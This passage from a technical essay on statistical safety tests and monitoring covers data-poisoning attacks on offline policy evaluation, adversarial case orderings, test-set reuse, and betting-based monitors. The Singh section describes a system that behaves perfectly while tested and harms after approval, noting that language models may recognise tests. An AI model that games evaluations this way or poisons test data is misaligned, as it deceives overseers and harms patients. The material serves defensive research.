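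Ozisik and Thomas then attacked two tests, one for a robot on a small grid and one for a simulated diabetes patient. Each log contained 1,500 genuine cases. The unsafe policy passed after they added 49 fabricated cases under ordinary importance sampling, and after they added one under the weighted form, which divides by the sum of the weights.

The number 49 was the same in both problems because of Hoeffding's inequality and the size of the largest weight, w, which made everything else negligible. The fabricated cases add about w × k ÷ (1,500 + k) to the average, while the margin is w × √(ln 20 ÷ 2(1,500 + k)) with delta at 0.05. The added amount first exceeds the margin at k = 49, or 3.2% of the enlarged log. In a larger log, a smaller share of fabricated cases is enough, because the margin is narrower. With 150,000 genuine cases, it would take about 475 fabricated ones, or 0.3%.

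The weighted form failed sooner because most genuine weights are tiny, so one case with an enormous weight can dominate the average. Ozisik and Thomas warn against concluding that the ordinary form is more robust. The weighted estimate was closer to the truth, so a small manipulation was enough to move it past the threshold. Only its huge margin protected the ordinary form, and that margin would also have rejected nearly every safe candidate.

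Counting the patients who stay well protected the doctor's test against missing actions, but it makes fabricated records more effective. Suppose B harms 30% of patients, which makes the candidate's risk 0.188, above the ceiling of 0.15. If the test puts a lower bound on the share who stay well, an attacker can get the candidate released by adding about 114 fabricated records of healthy B patients. If the test puts an upper bound on harm, the attacker needs about 2,070, because fabricated records can only dilute the harm already in the log. An attacker who can edit genuine records needs far fewer under either test. Relabelling about 80 of the 120 harmed B patients as unharmed would be enough, and the weights would still average 1 because relabelling doesn't change them.

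### Clipped weights

Ozisik and Thomas's repair, an algorithm called Panacea, caps the importance weights so that no single case can contribute much. The user chooses α and states how many cases an attacker may have added. For the ordinary form, Panacea sets the cap to α divided by the bracketed term in the formula above.

With the weighted form and α at 0.01, the attacker needed 65 fabricated cases to defeat the diabetes test instead of one. With the ordinary form and α at 0.1, the unsafe policy never passed in either problem, with up to 150 fabricated cases. But the protection depends on a strict choice of α. With the weighted form and α at 1, the cap had no effect, and one case was again enough to defeat the diabetes test.

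The cap can also make the test reject good policies. If the doctor wants α to be 0.01 against 20 fabricated records, the cap is about 1, which cuts the weight of every B patient from 3 to 1. Suppose B harms only 3% of patients, so that 97% would stay well under the candidate. The expected estimate with the cap is 59%, and the test rejects this safe candidate.

Panacea adds the assumption of an upper limit on the number of corrupted cases. In the experiments the algorithm received the true number, which a real user would not know. To set the limit, Ozisik and Thomas suggest using the known error rates of the systems that process the data. A NeurIPS reviewer replied that how realistic and tight such a limit is could vary greatly between fields. Another reviewer found it odd that the attacker never interferes with the choice of candidate. Such interference could make unsafe candidates more common,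 but a safety test on uncorrupted data would still pass each of them with probability at most delta.

Other algorithms probably need such a limit too. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, consider an attacker who can rewrite a fixed fraction of the records in any way. They prove that when the data don't cover every action, every learning algorithm has to know that fraction in advance. Their theorem concerns finding a good policy, not testing one, but the difficulty is similar. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (2025), a later paper on the same kind of attack, still treats limited coverage as the central challenge.

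### Small changes to genuine records

A subtler attacker shifts some of the recorded measurements without adding any. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods* (Lobo, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tested this attack on five estimators in simulations of cancer, HIV and three control problems. The estimators had to infer the propensities from the data, so false measurements could distort the weights as well as the predictions. Corrupting 3% to 5% of the recorded states produced errors of more than 340% in the estimated value of an HIV policy, and of 100% in a task where a car has to climb a hill.

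The methods that learn a model of future rewards did worst on HIV. The two that normalise their weights usually held up best, with errors below 1% in four of the five problems, but weighted importance sampling was off by 100% in the car task. Although a single fabricated case can defeat the weighted form, these two methods probably held up in most problems because this attacker could move each record only slightly and the experimenters kept every estimated propensity above 0.01. This made it much harder for one record to dominate the average.

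Lobo and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the data, the policy and the estimator. Random changes as large as the attacker's had almost no effect, so ordinary data-entry errors are probably much less dangerous than these figures suggest. The direction of the changes mattered more than the choice of records. In the cancer and HIV simulations, well-aimed changes to randomly chosen records did nearly as much damage as changes to the most influential ones.

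### Cases that arrive in an adversarial order

An attacker who can't touch the records may still choose which cases the system meets, and when. Adaptive conformal methods offer a guarantee even then. The original version comes from Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. Their system gives a set of possible answers for each case and makes an error if the true answer lies outside the set. After each case it updates a working error level:

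next level = current level + γ × (α − error)

Here α is the target error rate, γ is the size of the adjustment, and "error" is 1 or 0. A lower level produces larger, more conservative sets.

The proof uses no probability. If the level falls below 0, the system gives a set that contains every possible answer, so it can't make an error and the level rises. If the level goes above 1, the set is empty, so an error is certain and the level falls. The level therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Since the level equals its starting value plus γ times the running total of (α − error), that total must stay bounded too. This gives the same bound on the long-run average as for Opoku and Banahene's thresholds.

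Gibbs and Candès set γ to 0.005 in their experiments. With that value and a target and starting level of 10%, the average error rate after T cases differs from the target by at most 181 ÷ T. The average is therefore guaranteed to be within one percentage point of the target after 18,100 cases.

An adversary can do a lot of harm within this limit. If the first 1,800 cases are easy and the system gets them all right, the level climbs from 0.1 to 1. The adversary can then cause 223 errors in a row before the level drops below 0, yet the average error rate over all 2,023 cases is 11%, close to the target.

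The method often does better in practice, when nobody is working against it. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict the volatility of four stocks, which they chose because a fixed method clearly failed on them. Over two-year windows, the adaptive method's error rate varied no more than chance would explain, even for Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. But if the sequence of cases can be anything at all, a long-run guarantee is generally the best one can hope for, according to the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024). *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) presents a follow-up method with a bound on errors over shorter periods, but the bound assumes that the error rate varies smoothly with the system's setting.

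Enforcing the long-run average too strictly also does harm when there is no adversary. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) compares methods that enforce it with an ideal system whose chance of error is exactly 10% on every case. Over 10,000 independent cases, the ideal system would make 1,000 errors, give or take about 30. A method that must stay closer to 1,000 than that has to raise its chance of error after a run of successes. Gui and colleagues prove that there is a sharp boundary at 1/√T. If the permitted gap between the average and the target shrinks no faster than this, a method can satisfy it on every sequence and still match ordinary conformal prediction, up to a constant factor, when the data are well behaved. If the gap must shrink faster, the case-by-case error rate inevitably strays further from the target. Adaptive conformal inference with a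 fixed γ falls into this second group, and its error rate keeps fluctuating even if nothing in the environment changes.

### Certifying a threshold before using it

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, aim for a stronger guarantee, that the error rate among the answers a language model has released so far stays near or below a ceiling at every moment, not only in the long run. Their method resembles the monitor Kotte tested. It keeps a score for each of 15 possible uncertainty thresholds, and each score behaves like the winnings of a gambler who bets that the threshold is safe.

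Every score starts at 1. With a ceiling of 20% and a stake of 0.5, each correct answer that the threshold would release multiplies the score by 1.1, and each wrong one multiplies it by 0.6. If the true error rate is exactly 20%, the expected factor is 0.8 × 1.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 1, so the gambler has no advantage. If the error rate is higher, the score tends to shrink. Ville's inequality, a theorem about such bets, limits the chance that an unsafe threshold's score ever reaches 150 to at most 1 in 150. The method uses a threshold only while its score is at least 150, so the chance of ever certifying any of 15 unsafe thresholds is at most 10%. At this stake, a threshold needs at least 53 correct answers to qualify, even with no errors.

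Khosravi and Huo stress-tested the method by reordering medical and arithmetic questions in 16 settings, for example by putting the easy questions first. They ran each setting ten times.

| Method | Settings where it broke the ceiling | Settings where it released nothing | Runs that broke the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal selective acting | 0 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 0 of 160 |
| Conformal risk control, fixed threshold | 4 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 36 of 160 |
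| Adaptive conformal inference | 15 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 135 of 160 |
| Release every answer | 16 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 160 of 160 |

The new method had no violations, but it refused to act in more than half the settings. Most of these refusals were probably justified. Eight settings combined medical questions with a ceiling of 5% or 10%, and Khosravi and Huo report that no valid threshold exists for those combinations. Frequent refusal doesn't fully explain the lack of violations, since conformal risk control refused just as often and still exceeded the ceiling in four settings. Adaptive conformal inference was at a disadvantage because it targets the average over all cases, as in Kotte's experiments.

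The "adversarial" test was milder than an attack by a real adversary, who could watch the system and react. Three of the 16 settings used a random order, and the others used orders fixed in advance. The guarantee also covers the running average since the start, so it allows a burst of errors. At the stake above, a threshold that had released 500 correct answers in a row would lose its certification only after 84 consecutive errors. The theorem also assumes that a threshold's true error rate drifts by no more than the user has allowed for.

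Like Kotte's monitor, the method requires checking withheld answers too. To reduce this work, Khosravi and Huo tried checking only a random tenth of the answers to mathematics problems. The first certification then took about 705 cases on average instead of 70. The average error rate stayed below the ceiling, but 6 of 20 runs exceeded it at some point, compared with 1 of 20 when every answer was checked.

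### Systems that change after they pass

An adversary does even better by waiting until the test is over. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proved in October 2026 how much harm this permits. The theorem applies under four conditions:

- The adversary can tell when the system has passed.
- Nobody can withdraw the approval.
- Nobody inspects the system afterwards.
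- Until it passes, everything the tester can observe has the same probabilities as it would with a harmless system.

No test can distinguish two systems whose observable histories are identical in this sense. It makes no difference whether the tester adapts the questions along the way or picks them at random. The test passes the dangerous system exactly as often as the harmless one, just as a safety test treats two worlds alike if they produce the same log. Once the system has passed, the adversary is free to act. The expected number of extra harms is then at least

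H × (v − p) × q

where H is the number of uninspected cases after approval, v is the rate of harm once the adversary acts, p is the rate for the harmless system, and q is the lowest probability with which the test passes a harmless system.

Suppose the harmless system harms 2% of patients, the altered one harms 30%, and the test passes harmless systems at least 95% of the time. Over 1,000 cases, the expected extra harm is at least 1,000 × 0.28 × 0.95 = 266 patients. A longer or stricter test doesn't lower this bound unless it also passes fewer harmless systems. Singh calculates that for a system with a 45% event rate, ruling out a rate one point higher would take about 22,900 trials on average. Running that many trials still wouldn't change the bound, because the adversary behaves perfectly during every trial. A test that passed nothing would reduce the extra harm to zero but would be useless.

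The test's guarantee remains true, because it limits the chance of passing a system that is dangerous during the test, and this system was not dangerous then. But the system's behaviour during the test is not a reliable guide to its behaviour in use. Singh compares this to the devices that made cars meet emission limits in the laboratory but exceed them on the road.

The adversary can be the tested system or an outsider who controls its inputs, so the theorem doesn't require a deceptive model. A fixed dosing table can't change its behaviour by itself, because it always gives the same probabilities for the same inputs. A language model receives much richer inputs, which may reveal whether it is being tested. Singh cites studies which found that language models can often recognise tests, though one found that this had little effect on their behaviour. The safety test of Chittepu and colleagues,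 in which the candidate model answers held-out prompts, therefore relies on the model treating those prompts like any others.

### Monitoring after release

Singh's bound depends on the absence of inspection after approval, so continued monitoring can reduce the harm. Singh proposes a monitor that keeps a betting score like Khosravi and Huo's, except that it bets on danger. The user states a reference rate of harm, and the monitor shuts the system down permanently when the evidence against that rate is strong enough. If a is the allowed probability of a false alarm and p is the reference rate, the number of harms above the reference rate can't exceed

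√(½H × [ln(H ÷ a) + (1 − p) ÷ 4p]) + 1

whatever the adversary does, even one who can see the monitor's score.

With a reference rate of 2% and a 5% chance of a false alarm, this limit is about 106 patients over 1,000 cases and 351 over 10,000. Without monitoring, the expected extra harm in this example is at least 266 patients over 1,000 cases and 2,660 over 10,000. The advantage of monitoring grows with the number of cases because the limit rises roughly with the square root of that number. In simulated agent tasks, the monitor cut security violations from 12 to 3.8 per run of 24 tasks. Part of this reduction came from stopping early, because the monitored systems carried out only about 12 tasks per run on average.

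The monitor also depends on someone recording outcomes truthfully after release and having the power to stop the system. The reference rate must be no lower than the harmless system's real rate, or false alarms will be more common than stated. If it is higher, an adversary can cause extra harm up to the difference between the two rates. The limit counts harms but does not prevent them, so it gives little protection when a single harm would be catastrophic.

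### Repeated use of the same test data

When an algorithm returns "No Solution Found", its user is tempted to adjust the candidate and run the test again on the same records. SPIN does something similar when it reuses its test data in later rounds. Dividing delta by the number of candidates, as in the insulin experiment, works if the user lists them all in advance. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) points out that this correction fails when each new model depends on the test results of earlier ones.

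Using test data to build a prediction rule can make the rule score well above its true accuracy on that data. Suppose the outcomes of 2,000 test cases are coin flips, so every rule has a true accuracy of 50%. An analyst tries 200 rules that guess at random. By luck, each scores slightly above or below 50% on the test data. The analyst reverses the rules that scored below 50% and combines all 200 by majority vote. On the same data, the combined rule will score about 60%.

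The final rule's true accuracy is still 50%, because it only combines many small chance patterns in the test data. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.027 for a single rule and 0.046 for 201 rules, if they are chosen in advance. Both margins are too narrow here, since even the larger one gives a lower bound of about 55%. The test cases no longer behave like independent draws once we condition on the final rule, because their outcomes helped determine it.

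*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) describes how error can grow when a test set is reused. If k models are chosen independently of the n test cases, the error in the results is at most on the order of √(ln k ÷ n), but it can reach √(k ÷ n) if the models are chosen in response to earlier results. Errors on real benchmarks have been much smaller than this worst case, despite years of reuse. The paper attributes this partly to people submitting similar models, so that each new test reveals little. This is somewhat reassuring for ordinary research, but a program that automatically searches for whatever passes could come closer to the worst case.

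The simplest remedy is to collect new data for every test, but this takes many more cases. Suppose a user wants to estimate the error rates of 20 models to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence in all 20 estimates. If the user chose the models in advance, one shared test set of about 1,340 cases is enough by Hoeffding's inequality. With a new test set for each model, the total is about 26,700.

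A cheaper approach is to limit what the analyst learns from each test. The key idea in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) is that a test set stays useful as long as a short description can capture everything the analyst has learned from it. The margin then has to cover only the candidates that the analyst could have reached through the possible sequences of results. For the doctor's log of 2,000 cases, with a largest weight of 3 and up to 20 tests, the margins are as follows:

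| What the analyst learns | Candidates the margin must cover | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| One test only | 1 | 0.082 |
| Pass or fail, stopping at the first pass | 20 | 0.116 |
| Pass or fail, continuing after a pass | About 1 million | 0.195 |
| A score with 100 possible values | About 10³⁸ | 0.451 |

An analyst who stops at the first passing result sees only failures before then. This leaves only one path to follow, so the margin has to cover only 20 candidates. If B harms 3% of patients, the safe candidate would still usually pass, with an expected bound of 0.142 against the ceiling of 0.15. If the analyst instead sees a score after each test, the margin alone is three times the ceiling.

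The 2015 paper also proposes a "reusable holdout", a program that checks the analyst's hypotheses against the test data and limits how much its answers reveal. The analyst can study the training data freely but can use the test data only through this program. This protection eventually runs out. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of bad hypotheses it can handle grows only with the square of the number of test cases.

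## Which premises can be checked, and when

Some premises of the safety test can be checked before release. For example, an auditor can find out whether an analyst reused the test data by reading the records of who opened them and when. Other premises can be checked only as the candidate's outcomes come in, such as whether next year's patients will respond to a drug as last year's did. A few can't be checked with any data the tester can have.

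### Three classes of premise

| Premise | When a tester can check it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The logged propensities are right | Before release, in part | Importance weights should average 1 in every recorded group, and large errors usually break this |
| The data cover the candidate's actions | Before release, for logged situations | The tester has both policies' probabilities and can compare them case by case |
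| The cases are independent | Before release, in part | Repeat visits and runs of similar outcomes are visible in the log, but only to someone who looks for that kind of link |
| The choice of candidate made no use of the test data | Before release | Code and access records show who used the data |
| Deployment has the same population | After release | Recorded traits of new patients need no labels, but unrecorded ones show only through outcomes |
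| Each action keeps its average cost | After release | Only new outcomes show what an action does now |
| The test and the release leave behaviour unchanged | After release | People and systems can react to a release only once it has happened |
| No hidden factor drove both actions and outcomes | Never from the log | A confounded log can look exactly like an unconfounded one |
| Nobody tampered with the records | Never from the log | A careful forger can copy the pattern of genuine records |
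| Weighted costs have a known maximum | Never, unless the maximum follows from how the user defines the score | A finite log may simply lack the largest cost |

After release, the candidate chooses the treatments, so the tester can measure its harm rate much more directly, as a plain average over its own patients with no importance weights. If the true rate is above the ceiling, enough outcomes will show it, whichever premise failed. The outcomes would reflect both a hidden confounder and a change in the drug's effects, but the tester may not be able to tell the two apart. The outcomes also cover only past cases, so a harm rate below the ceiling in June doesn't prove that the rate will be below it in July.

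A randomised trial can expose a confounder, as the trial of hormone therapy did. But a hospital that could run such a trial of the candidate would have little need to estimate the candidate's risk from old records.

### Two impossibility results

Better statistics can't remove the last class of premises. In 1956, Bahadur and Savage proved that no useful test exists for bounding an average when a single value can be arbitrarily large.

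Suppose a hospital scores harm in dollars. The candidate costs $100 per patient on average, and the ceiling is $150. A second version of the world is the same except that one patient in a million suffers a disaster costing $100 million, which adds $100 to the average and makes the candidate unsafe. A log of 2,000 patients from this second version contains no such disaster 99.8% of the time, and then it looks just like a log from the first. A test that approves the unsafe candidate at most 5% of the time can therefore approve the safe one at most 5.01% of the time. More data don't help, because the same argument works with a rarer and costlier disaster.

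This argument does not apply to Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes a known maximum. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, make the same assumption about the losses they monitor. They explain that without some further restriction, an unbounded loss makes it impossible to say how far the observed average is from the true one.

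The second result concerns domain adaptation, the use of labelled data from one population to build a model for another. In 2010, Ben-David, Lu and colleagues considered an algorithm that is given inputs from the new population but none of its outcomes. They showed that covariate shift, the assumption that a given input has the same outcome probabilities in both populations, is not enough for success. The two sets of inputs must also be similar, and some available rule must do well on both populations. Covariate shift with only one of these conditions is still insufficient. A tester can compare the inputs but can't check whether a rule does well on the new population without its outcomes, which the tester doesn't have.

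Podkopaev and Ramdas write that the covariate-shift and label-shift assumptions cannot be verified and are often unrealistic. During an epidemic, for example, a disease may become more common while mutations change its symptoms, which breaks both assumptions.

### What a passed check is worth

The power of a check is the probability that it detects a failure of a given size. A check with low power usually passes whether or not the premise is true, so a pass is weak evidence. Bayes' rule gives the exact effect:

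odds of failure after a pass = odds before × (1 − power) ÷ (1 − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a hospital thinks there is a 20% chance that a treatment's harm rate has risen from 5% to 8%. It follows up 100 patients and raises an alarm if ten or more are harmed. This check has a false-alarm rate of 2.8% and a power of only 28%. Passing it lowers the chance of a rise from 20% to 16%. A check with 90% power and a 5% false-alarm rate would lower it to under 3%.

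If a check's power is no higher than its false-alarm rate, passing it is no evidence that the premise holds. This is roughly the case for a check of the average importance weight when errors in the log cancel across groups.

### The cost of finding out late

A check with 90% power needs many more patients. Let p₀ be the acceptable harm rate and p₁ the rate the hospital wants to detect. With 5% false alarms, the usual large-sample formula for the number of labelled cases, meaning cases whose outcome is known, is

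n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.282 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)]²

For a rise from 5% to 8%, this gives about 550 cases. At an 8% harm rate, about 44 of those patients are harmed before the alarm.

| Harm rate rises from 5% to | Labelled cases needed | Patients harmed among them | Harmed beyond the 5% expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 4,400 | 264 | 44 |
| 8% | 550 | 44 | 17 |
| 10% | 220 | 22 | 11 |
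| 20% | 34 | 7 | 5 |

A small rise in the rate of harm does more total harm before detection than a large one, because the number of cases needed to detect a rise is roughly proportional to the inverse square of its size.

These figures also assume that the hospital learns every patient's outcome immediately. If it follows up only one patient in ten, it treats about 5,500 patients before it has 550 outcomes, and about 440 of them come to harm. If harm also takes 90 days to appear and the hospital treats 20 patients a day, it treats another 1,800 while waiting for the last results, and about 144 of them come to harm.

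### Tests that allow a look after every case

The formula allows only one check of the data, at the end. A hospital would rather check the data after each patient, but repeating a test with a 5% false-alarm rate each time increases the overall chance of a false alarm. A sequential test keeps the total chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level, however often the user checks.

Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor computes an upper bound on the model's original risk from held-out data. As outcomes arrive, it updates a lower bound on the average risk since deployment. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a tolerance the user chose. The user can also replace the original risk with a fixed ceiling. The distribution may keep changing in any way, and a harmless shift should not trigger an alarm.

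Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, use a betting score instead, as Singh's monitor does. The score starts at 1, and each outcome multiplies it by

1 + λ × (cost − ceiling)

where λ is the stake, which the monitor must set before it sees the outcome. If the expected cost never exceeds the ceiling, the chance that the score ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ, by Ville's inequality. With δ at 0.05, the monitor raises an alarm at a score of 20. This guarantee needs no assumption about the kind of shift, but the monitor needs the true outcome of every case.

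With a ceiling of 5% and a stake of 0.63, each harmed patient multiplies the score by 1.6 and each unharmed one by 0.968. If the true harm rate is 8%, the alarm comes after about 400 patients on average, about 32 of whom are harmed. This is fewer than 550 because the monitor can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, although an unlucky run can last much longer.

The stake of 0.63 is best for a rate of 8%, but the hospital would not know that rate in advance. If it had prepared for a rise to 20%, the best stake would be 3.16. Each harmed patient would then multiply the score by 4, and each unharmed one by 0.842. At a true rate of 8%, this score tends to shrink, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 27%. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) reports a simulation in which a monitor designed for the wrong alternative raised no alarm in any of 500 runs of 300 observations,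 even though the hypothesis it was testing was false. Spreading the initial score over several stakes reduces the risk of missing a real increase.

A long safe period causes another delay. Suppose the harm rate is 3% for the first 1,000 patients and then jumps to 8%. By the time of the jump, the betting score has typically shrunk to about one 25-millionth, and it takes about 2,500 more patients to reach 20. Monitoring the average harm rate since deployment has a similar problem, because that average stays below 5% for the next 667 patients.

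Restarting the score whenever it falls below 1 solves this, but weakens the guarantee. The chance of a false alarm within m cases is then at most m/A, where A is the alarm level. To keep that chance to at most 5% over 10,000 cases, the hospital must set A to 200,000. Detecting a jump in the harm rate to 8% would then take about 1,500 patients, about 120 of whom would come to harm.

In some problems, no method does better than betting. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) studies tests of whether an environment still fits a model with stated limits on its transition probabilities. For a broad class of such models, the paper proves that any monitor with a valid false-alarm rate has a betting counterpart that raises the alarm at least as early on every possible sequence of events.

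### When labels are scarce

Inputs are free to collect, while outcomes often require expensive review, so some methods monitor inputs alone. Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, check how often a network is confident enough to answer. A change in that rate reveals a shift, but they note that the corresponding bound on errors would need labels.

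A shift in the inputs may do no harm. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) took a model trained to predict incomes in California and tested it on census records from elsewhere. The average inputs for Washington, DC, and South Dakota differed from California's by similar amounts. The model's error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in DC, but rose to 27.8% in South Dakota.

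Cao therefore uses the inputs only to decide when to buy labels, and bases alarms on the labels. The theory covers a monitor that may label only a fraction b of cases while all is well. If it chooses those cases from past labels alone, its worst-case delay, to a first approximation, is at least

ln A ÷ h + 1/b

where A is again the alarm level and h measures how much evidence each labelled case provides. For a rise from 5% to 8%, h is 0.0081. The first term is the time needed to gather evidence even if every case has a label. The second is the wait for the next label. With b at 1%, harm may begin just after the monitor has labelled a case, and it then learns nothing for about 100 more.

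A harmful change that also shifts the inputs can trigger labelling at once and remove most of this wait. In Cao's census experiments, the best monitor without such a trigger took 3.4 to 19.5 times as long to detect such changes. But when Cao changed the outcomes but not the inputs, the trigger was nearly useless. In the hardest setting, which allowed labels for 0.2% of cases, the input-triggered monitor raised no alarm in any of 500 runs of 200,000 cases. A monitor that used past labels missed the change in 2 runs, and a combination of the two missed it in 49. In DC, where nothing was wrong and the error rate had fallen, the trigger still requested more than 99% of the labels.

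In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) use a second model to label most cases and a few true labels to correct that model's average error. The false-alarm guarantee holds however inaccurate the second model is, as long as the cases with true labels are a random sample of current cases.

They monitored a small language model that answered 16 questions per step, one of which had a true label. The questions became harder at step 200, and the model's average risk crossed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 530 with true labels alone. When a second model also supplied labels, it came at about step 500, still some 3,500 questions after the crossing. With the best labelling model they tried, the alarm came at step 450 on average.

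Other methods, such as the one in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), use no true labels. Zhang and colleagues object that guarantees for such methods depend on hard-to-validate assumptions about the monitored model's calibration. They tested a different label-free monitor on images that became gradually noisier, and it never raised an alarm, although the risk had crossed the limit.

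Monitoring inputs and outcomes together can also help explain an alarm. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) runs one monitor on the inputs and another on the model's errors. The error monitor adapts to mild changes in the inputs, so it should not raise an alarm if a hospital's patients become younger and easier to diagnose. If a new infection is unusually severe in children, the error monitor raises an alarm but the input monitor does not, which points to concept shift. The monitoring guarantee has its own premises, including one that the theory needs but early versions of the paper left out. The researchers later added it.

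### Certificates after a shift

*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) directly tests what happens to an existing guarantee when users' requests change. The programs studied sort requests by purpose and decline to act when unsure. Each had a certificate that at least 90% of the requests it acted on were sorted correctly. The researchers then changed the requests in two ways, using five trained models with 30 repetitions each.

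Priye and colleagues first created a label-prior shift by raising the share of requests that fit none of the known purposes from about 6% in the original data to 30%. Precision under the old settings fell to 75.3%. Reweighting the calibration data by the exact new shares restored precision to 93.5%, but the program then acted on only 45.5% of requests. When they estimated the shares instead, the program acted on 68.7% of requests, but precision was 86.7%, below the certified level.

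In the second change, some confident, correct answers became wrong, but how common each input is stayed the same. Every reweighting factor is therefore 1, and reweighting changes nothing. A test that uses only inputs can't help either. It raises an alarm exactly as often as it would without the shift, so its power equals its false-alarm rate.

Recalibrating with new labels brought precision back to 91.3% when the change had a severity of 5%, but the program acted on only about half of requests. At 10%, it could not obtain a certificate in any repetition. Even when a certificate is possible, there may be too few labels to obtain it. Priye and colleagues calculate that a program with a true error rate of 5% needs 179 labelled answers for an 80% chance of certifying that the rate is below 10%. If it needs separate certificates for 50 groups, it needs 450 answers in each group, or 13,407 in each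 if the true error rate is 9%.

They also tested a monitor that labelled 5% of the traffic and checked for a shift at 40 checkpoints. It detected a 2.5% shift within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. If someone had put the chance of such a shift at 20%, the absence of an alarm should lower their estimate only to 18% or 19%.

### Auditing the cases themselves

An alternative is to sample from the cases the guarantee is about to cover. Manoharan (2026) applies this to electricity grids in *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift*. Operators must know whether the loss of any single line would overload another. A full calculation for every line takes too long to repeat after every control decision, so they use a quick approximation to skip the outages that look harmless. The approximation can fail when a new controller runs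 the grid in an unfamiliar way.

Manoharan's method draws a new random sample of possible outages at every control decision and runs the full calculation on the sample. It uses the results to set a threshold on a quick, approximate danger score. It then runs the full calculation on the outages above the threshold and skips the rest. With a chosen confidence, the share of outages below the threshold that would cause an overload stays within a limit. If the approximate score is bad, the method skips fewer outages, but the guarantee still holds.

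The experiments set the limit at 15% and the confidence at 90%. On a simulated grid of 1,354 nodes under a new controller, the methods compared as follows:

| Method | Skipped outages that would cause an overload | Share of full calculations run |
|---|---|---|
| Skip whatever the approximation predicts is safe | 33.5% | 1% |
| Threshold set on past data | 67.1% | 0% |
| Check only the outages with the worst scores | 6.8% | 47% |
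| New random audit | 1.1% | 47% |

Checking the worst scores also met the limit here, but it gives no guarantee, and without an audit the operator wouldn't know how many outages to check. The audit saves less computation when conditions change sharply. On a smaller grid, a controller that minimised cost without regard to outages raised the overall rate of overloads from 30% to 61%. The audited method kept the rate among skipped outages at 4.3%, but had to run 84% of the full calculations.

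This approach needs no assumption about the future because each guarantee covers a fixed, known list of outages. It has two premises instead. The sample must be random, chosen without regard to the results, and the full calculation must be right. The guarantee covers overloads only. The full calculation also gives voltages, but Manoharan's theorem leaves voltage limits out. The sample must also be large enough. If no sampled outage causes an overload, the minimum is

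ln δ ÷ ln(1 − limit)

rounded up. This is 15 outages for a limit of 15% at 90% confidence, and 45 for a limit of 5%. The version in the experiments chose its sample size after seeing some results, which raised the first figure to 27.

An operator can satisfy the random-sample premise by design, much as an experimenter can randomise a log. It is harder to find a way to learn the outcome before anyone is harmed. The grid calculation shows what an outage would do without cutting a line, and a reviewer can read a chatbot's draft replies before they are sent. A hospital usually cannot do the same for a drug, because it learns whether a dose harms a patient by giving it.

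## Replacing an exact premise with a limit on its failure

A hospital that can't learn the effect of a dose in advance can assume that a premise fails by no more than a stated amount, rather than that it holds exactly. It can then require the candidate to be safe in the worst case within that limit. Several repairs in earlier sections have this form, including Shifty's intervals for group shares, the Γ that limits confounding, and Panacea's limit on fabricated records.

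Write U for the set of deployment conditions that the user is prepared to allow for. The requirement becomes

Pr(highest risk of a(D) under any condition in U ≤ ceiling) ≥ 1 − δ

If U contains only the conditions behind the test data, this is the original guarantee. A larger U is more likely to contain the real conditions, but fewer candidates will pass.

### Total variation distance

The most general way to define U is by a distance between probability distributions. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between any event's probabilities under the two. If it is 0.04, no event's probability differs by more than four percentage points. Equivalently, one could pair the cases in the two populations so that all but 4% of the pairs contain identical cases.

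When the harm score is 0 or 1, harm is itself an event. If the test population and the deployment population differ by at most ε, it follows at once that

risk in deployment ≤ risk in the test population + ε

The result also holds for scores anywhere between 0 and 1. It applies to any kind of shift, because the distance covers changes both in who the patients are and in what a treatment does to them. The bound is exact when every changed case goes from unharmed to harmed.

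In the doctor's example, where B harms 3% of patients, the expected upper bound on the candidate's risk was 0.108 and the ceiling was 0.15. The release remains justified for any shift up to 0.15 − 0.108 = 0.042. This is the breakdown point, the largest violation of a premise for which the conclusion still holds. Because the candidate gives B to 60% of patients, a rise in B's harm rate from 3% to 10% would reach this limit (0.6 × 0.07 = 0.042).

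The certificate fails at the breakdown point, but the candidate would still be safe there, with a true risk of only 0.068. Most of the gap between 0.068 and the ceiling is the margin for sampling error. With 200,000 cases, the bound falls to 0.034 and the breakdown point rises to 0.116. With unlimited data, the breakdown point would reach 0.124, where B harms about 24% of patients and the candidate becomes unsafe. In earlier examples, more data could not make up for a false premise, but here it lets the user tolerate a larger failure of the premise.

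The allowance is smaller if the fault is in the log. A weighted cost can be as high as 3 in this example, so if the log's distribution differs by ε from the one it should have, the expected estimate can be wrong by 3ε. The breakdown point is then 0.014. With ten decisions and a largest weight of 59,049, the breakdown point would be practically zero.

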